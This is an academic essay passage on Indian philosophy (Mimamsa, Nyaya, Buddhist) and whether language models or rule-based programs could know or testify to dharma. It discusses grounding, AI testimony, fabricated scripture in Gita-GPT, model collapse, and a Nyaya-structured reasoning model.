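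A critic could reply that a good reasoner would not treat the two worlds as equally likely, because it prefers the simpler account of its data, and the account without heaven is simpler. Kumarila would object that failing to observe heaven is no evidence against it, since nobody would observe it even if it existed. The critic can accept this and still argue that countless other unseen results fit the data equally well, including one in which the agnihotra leads to hell. This seems right, but it would move the machine closer to the Charvaka view that there is no dharma to know, rather than help it discover any.

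The mathematical example is harder for Mimamsa to explain, because Kumarila describes inference as extending an observed connection to a new case, as from smoke to fire, and a proof about operators does not fit that description well. If people can know some things by reasoning alone, perhaps duties are among them, as Immanuel Kant believed. Kumarila and Mandana have an answer, because they treat the link between a rite and its result as causal, and nobody can prove a causal link from definitions. Prabhakara treats dharma as a duty, so he needs a separate argument that reason alone cannot establish duties. The modern logics of Mimamsa do not give him one, because logicians built them to derive obligations only from other obligations.

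### What a language model could learn from the Veda

A language model learns to predict which words come next in a text, which seems a poor way to learn about duties. *Dharma and the Enjoined Subject* quotes Freschi's remark that the Veda is not a fortune teller, since it tells people what they should do and not what will happen tomorrow. A model that expects "should sacrifice" to follow "one who desires heaven" has learned something about Sanskrit texts, but not necessarily that anyone should sacrifice.

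However, a model can learn about more than words by predicting them. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, discusses Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its outputs changed. Someone might similarly hope that a model trained on everything people have written could recover the hidden connection between rites and their results.

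But Othello-GPT could recover the board position because the legal moves depended on it. Reynolds points out that the list of moves contains enough information to work out the position. Human writing would contain evidence of where sacrificers go after death only if someone's words had depended on it. Mimamsakas deny that anyone's words ever did, because they hold that nobody perceives dharma. Buddhists and Jains think their founders perceived it, and Nyaya philosophers think God composed the Veda, so if any of them are right, the training text may well contain the evidence the model needs. The model would still have to tell the true teaching from its rivals. The Veda and the Jain scriptures contradict each other about animal sacrifice, and the model has no observation that could decide between them.

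The injunctions themselves are in the training text, so Mimamsakas do not need to look for traces in human writing. On Kumarila's theory, anyone who understands the agnihotra sentence has a cognition that stands until something overrides it, so the issue for him is whether the model understands the sentence. On the Mimamsa account, a child learns the word "cow" by watching what adults do when they hear it, but a model trained only on text never sees the cow. Reynolds describes a thought experiment by Bender and Koller in which an octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages, though it can observe neither island. Bender and Koller conclude that its replies have no connection to the things the islanders discuss. Other philosophers think that words can refer to things even for someone who knows them only through text.

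The word "heaven" is unusual here because no human learner has seen heaven either. But people know happiness from their own experience, and Kumarila attributed this knowledge to an inner sense. If a language model has no comparable experience, a Mimamsaka could say that it uses the word "heaven" without knowing what a sacrificer hopes for. And if the model understands nothing, it has no cognition, so the doctrine of intrinsic validity does not apply to it.

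### Whether its answers are testimony

A person who consults the model may learn something even if the model knows nothing. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people already treat AI answers about facts as testimony, not just as the output of a tool, but dismiss the same systems' answers about their own inner states. Kumarila would instead distinguish things that some human source could have observed from things that none could. A model's success in mathematics would give no more reason to trust its answers about heaven than the village doctor's success with fevers would give to trust the doctor's.

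Suppose a woman asks a model which rite leads to heaven, and it prints the agnihotra injunction word for word. Kumarila could say that she has learned about dharma from the Veda, as she would from a printed copy. If the model composes an answer instead, a Nyaya philosopher would look for a speaker who knows the truth and wants to communicate it. *Texts Without Authors*, a paper on the meaning of AI-generated literature, argues that the model is not an author because it has no intentions about the text, and that the person who typed the request is not one either because he did not know what the text would contain. The woman could still be receiving testimony from the people whose books the model was trained on, but an answer that blends thousands of them has no single speaker whose knowledge and honesty she could assess.

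Dharmakirti held that a listener can infer from words only what the speaker wants to say. Without such a wish, the words may still be evidence of whatever caused them, as smoke is evidence of fire. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, made this kind of inference about language models' usual denial that they are conscious. She found that its stock wording was almost absent from the huge body of text on which the models were first trained, but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers used later. The denial is therefore good evidence about the dialogues, whether or not the model is conscious.

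Šekrst uses two conditions, reference and causation, to decide whether such an output is evidence for what it reports. Roughly, the words must be about the thing reported, and that thing must have helped produce them. An answer about the agnihotra would fail the causal condition if no human writer ever had access to the rite's result. Mimamsakas cannot use this condition against the machine without casting doubt on the Veda, because nothing caused an eternal text to contain the sentences it does. Dharmakirti made much the same complaint when he asked why a text with no author should be true.

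Mimamsakas would deny that a machine's text is authorless in their sense, since they hold that the Veda has no beginning and owes nothing to any person, while a model's output has a date and derives from what people wrote. They would also disagree with *Texts Without Authors*, which argues that readers should interpret apparently authorless writing by imagining an ideal author with a full command of the language. A Mimamsaka who read the Veda this way would be giving it an author, if only an imaginary one. Their own view is closer to the rival theory that the paper rejects, on which the conventions of the language settle the meaning, though they deny that people created those conventions.

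### How human error returns

Kumarila compared harmlessness learned from Buddhist books to milk in a dog-skin bag. He would presumably have thought no better of an accurate statement about the agnihotra from a language model. The model learned from Mimamsakas, from Charvakas who mocked the rite, and from translators who made mistakes, and it could repeat any of them. *The Inconsistency Critique* maintains that no way of training a model leaves its testimony untainted. Nyaya philosophers and Buddhists can accept this because they expect to sift human sources anyway. For a Mimamsaka it is a serious fault, since he preferred the Veda to a sermon for its freedom from human error.

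Models also invent scripture. In *Uncovering Algorithmic Avidyā in Generative AI*, Dana and Adnyana (2026) compared Gita-GPT's answers to 15 prompts about Balinese Hindu theology with authoritative texts and report that it fabricated sacred verses. Because the prompts were few and designed to expose weaknesses, the test cannot show how often an ordinary user would meet a false verse, but it shows that this can happen. According to Reynolds, training on text preserves general patterns better than exact details, so a model that cannot look things up can describe a subject well and still make up quotations and references.

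Brahmins tried to learn the exact words before they inquired into the meaning. A language model working from memory is more like Manu, who passed on only the meaning, except that nobody can cite the model's good character as a reason to trust it. Many current systems can avoid much of this problem by retrieving the verse from a reliable edition. The reader can then check the quotation, but still can't check whether the rite leads to heaven.

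Errors can also build up as new models train on what older ones wrote. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small early model, on its own output. With each round, its word frequencies moved further from those in human writing. Modern developers can avoid this deterioration by mixing in fresh human text. But the experiment resembles Shabara's line of blind men, each of whom learned about colour from the one before. Just as more blind men would not help, more human writers would not help a model discover dharma if none of them had access to it.

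### A program with the Veda and the rules

Unlike the sensor machine, the ritual program has a Vedic injunction as a premise. From "one who desires heaven should offer the agnihotra" and related texts, it could work out who should make the offering, with what, and in what order. A Mimamsaka should accept its conclusions if it applies the rules correctly, since he reaches his own in the same way, but he would deny that it had discovered dharma. *Dharma and the Enjoined Subject* explains that, for Jaimini, a sentence counts as an injunction because it lays down something not already known. The discovery, if that is the word, happens when someone understands the injunction, and the program only works out what the injunction requires.

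The program would first have to sort the Veda's sentences by type. Jaimini divides the Veda into injunctions, mantras, names of rites, prohibitions and explanatory passages that mostly praise what the injunctions command. If the program took the passages that credit the Veda to the god Prajapati as reports of fact, it would conclude that the Veda has an author, and a Mimamsaka would have to reject the result.

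A Nyaya philosopher could agree with everything the program derives and still ask why anyone should believe the text. He would want evidence that its author was reliable, which the rules of interpretation do not provide. Unlike the Mimamsaka, he holds that a cognition's validity comes from outside it.

A Buddhist would object, as Dharmakirti did, that people who follow a reading of the Veda are relying on the reader. Jaimini and his commentators wrote the rules and a programmer turned them into code, so people who trust the program are trusting all of them. A computer makes fewer slips than a tired scholar, but it can't check whether its rules are right. The logics of Prabhakara, Kumarila and Mandana treat the Shyena differently, and a program would reproduce whichever logic its programmer chose. It could also apply Dharmakirti's three tests to the Veda faster than a person could, but a text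 that passes them may still be wrong about heaven.

### Knowing a duty and having one

A program that knew dharma would not necessarily be required, or even allowed, to perform the agnihotra. The sixth book of the *Mimamsa Sutra* covers who may sacrifice. *Dharma and the Enjoined Subject* translates aphorism 6.1.5 as saying that injunctions apply only to someone able to carry out the act in all its details. A robot could pour milk into a fire at dusk, but the sacrificer must also pay the priests, and a robot has no property to pay them with.

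Desire is another condition. Jaimini argues that women want the results of sacrifices as much as men do, and he treats a wife as a co-owner of the rite because she desires its results. Where the Veda mentions no result, he supplies heaven, reasoning that everyone wants it equally. It is far from clear that "everyone" includes a machine. A program that does not want happiness is not "one who desires heaven", so the injunction to sacrifice does not apply to it. The *Shatapatha Brahmana*, a Vedic text on ritual, describes man as the only animal that sacrifices.

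People can also understand an injunction without being entitled to perform the rite. A shudra who overhears the injunction and knows Sanskrit can understand it fully, but the Mimamsa rules bar him from the rite even if he wishes for heaven.

For Kumarila and Mandana, a machine in the shudra's position could in principle know that the agnihotra leads to heaven, as a man with no headache can know that a medicine cures headaches. Prabhakara, however, holds that a person who understands a command is already aware of a duty, so a machine that the command does not address could know at most that other people have one. *Dharma and the Enjoined Subject* reports Francis Clooney's distinction between the content of an injunction and its force, which makes the hearer begin to act. The distinction helps clarify the disagreement, since a program could process the content of every injunction in the Veda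 without feeling the force of any.

### Attempts to build these theories into AI

A few researchers have begun to build Indian theories of knowledge into AI systems. In the most direct attempt, *Pramana*, Sathish (2026) trained two small language models to solve logic puzzles in six steps taken from the Nyaya school. The steps are to state what is in doubt, name the source of the evidence, set out a five-part argument, test the conclusion by supposing the opposite, look for fallacies, and decide whether the result is knowledge or only a hypothesis. Sathish considered other Indian traditions but chose Nyaya for this step-by-step method, and describes Mimamsa as concerned mainly with scripture and the analysis of meaning.

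The smaller model was trained on 20 worked examples and the larger on 55. On ten new puzzles, each model kept strictly to the required format four times, but the larger model got all ten answers right. Ten puzzles are a small test, and the larger model was built on one that could already reason, so its score does not show how much the Nyaya steps contributed. The puzzles contained all the information needed to solve them, so the models never had to decide whether to believe a witness, the subject of the Nyaya account of testimony.

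Dana and Adnyana used the theory of knowledge to audit Gita-GPT rather than to train a model. They classified its failures under perception, inference, analogy and testimony, the four means of knowledge in Balinese Hinduism. Its invented verses came under testimony, and its failure to recognise how place and local custom affect what is proper came under perception. They want Balinese religious authorities to supervise such systems, and they want developers to build a regional language model and align its training with the principles of dharma.

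The Mimamsa claim poses a problem for that last proposal. In such training, people usually rate a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind they rate highly. Reynolds points out that this steers the model towards whatever the raters approve of, which improves its accuracy only where they can check the facts. Balinese priests know which rites their community accepts, and they could teach a model to respect those rites. But if Mimamsakas are right, no priest can check which rites lead to heaven, so the raters would have to learn dharma from the Veda before they could train a machine to follow it.
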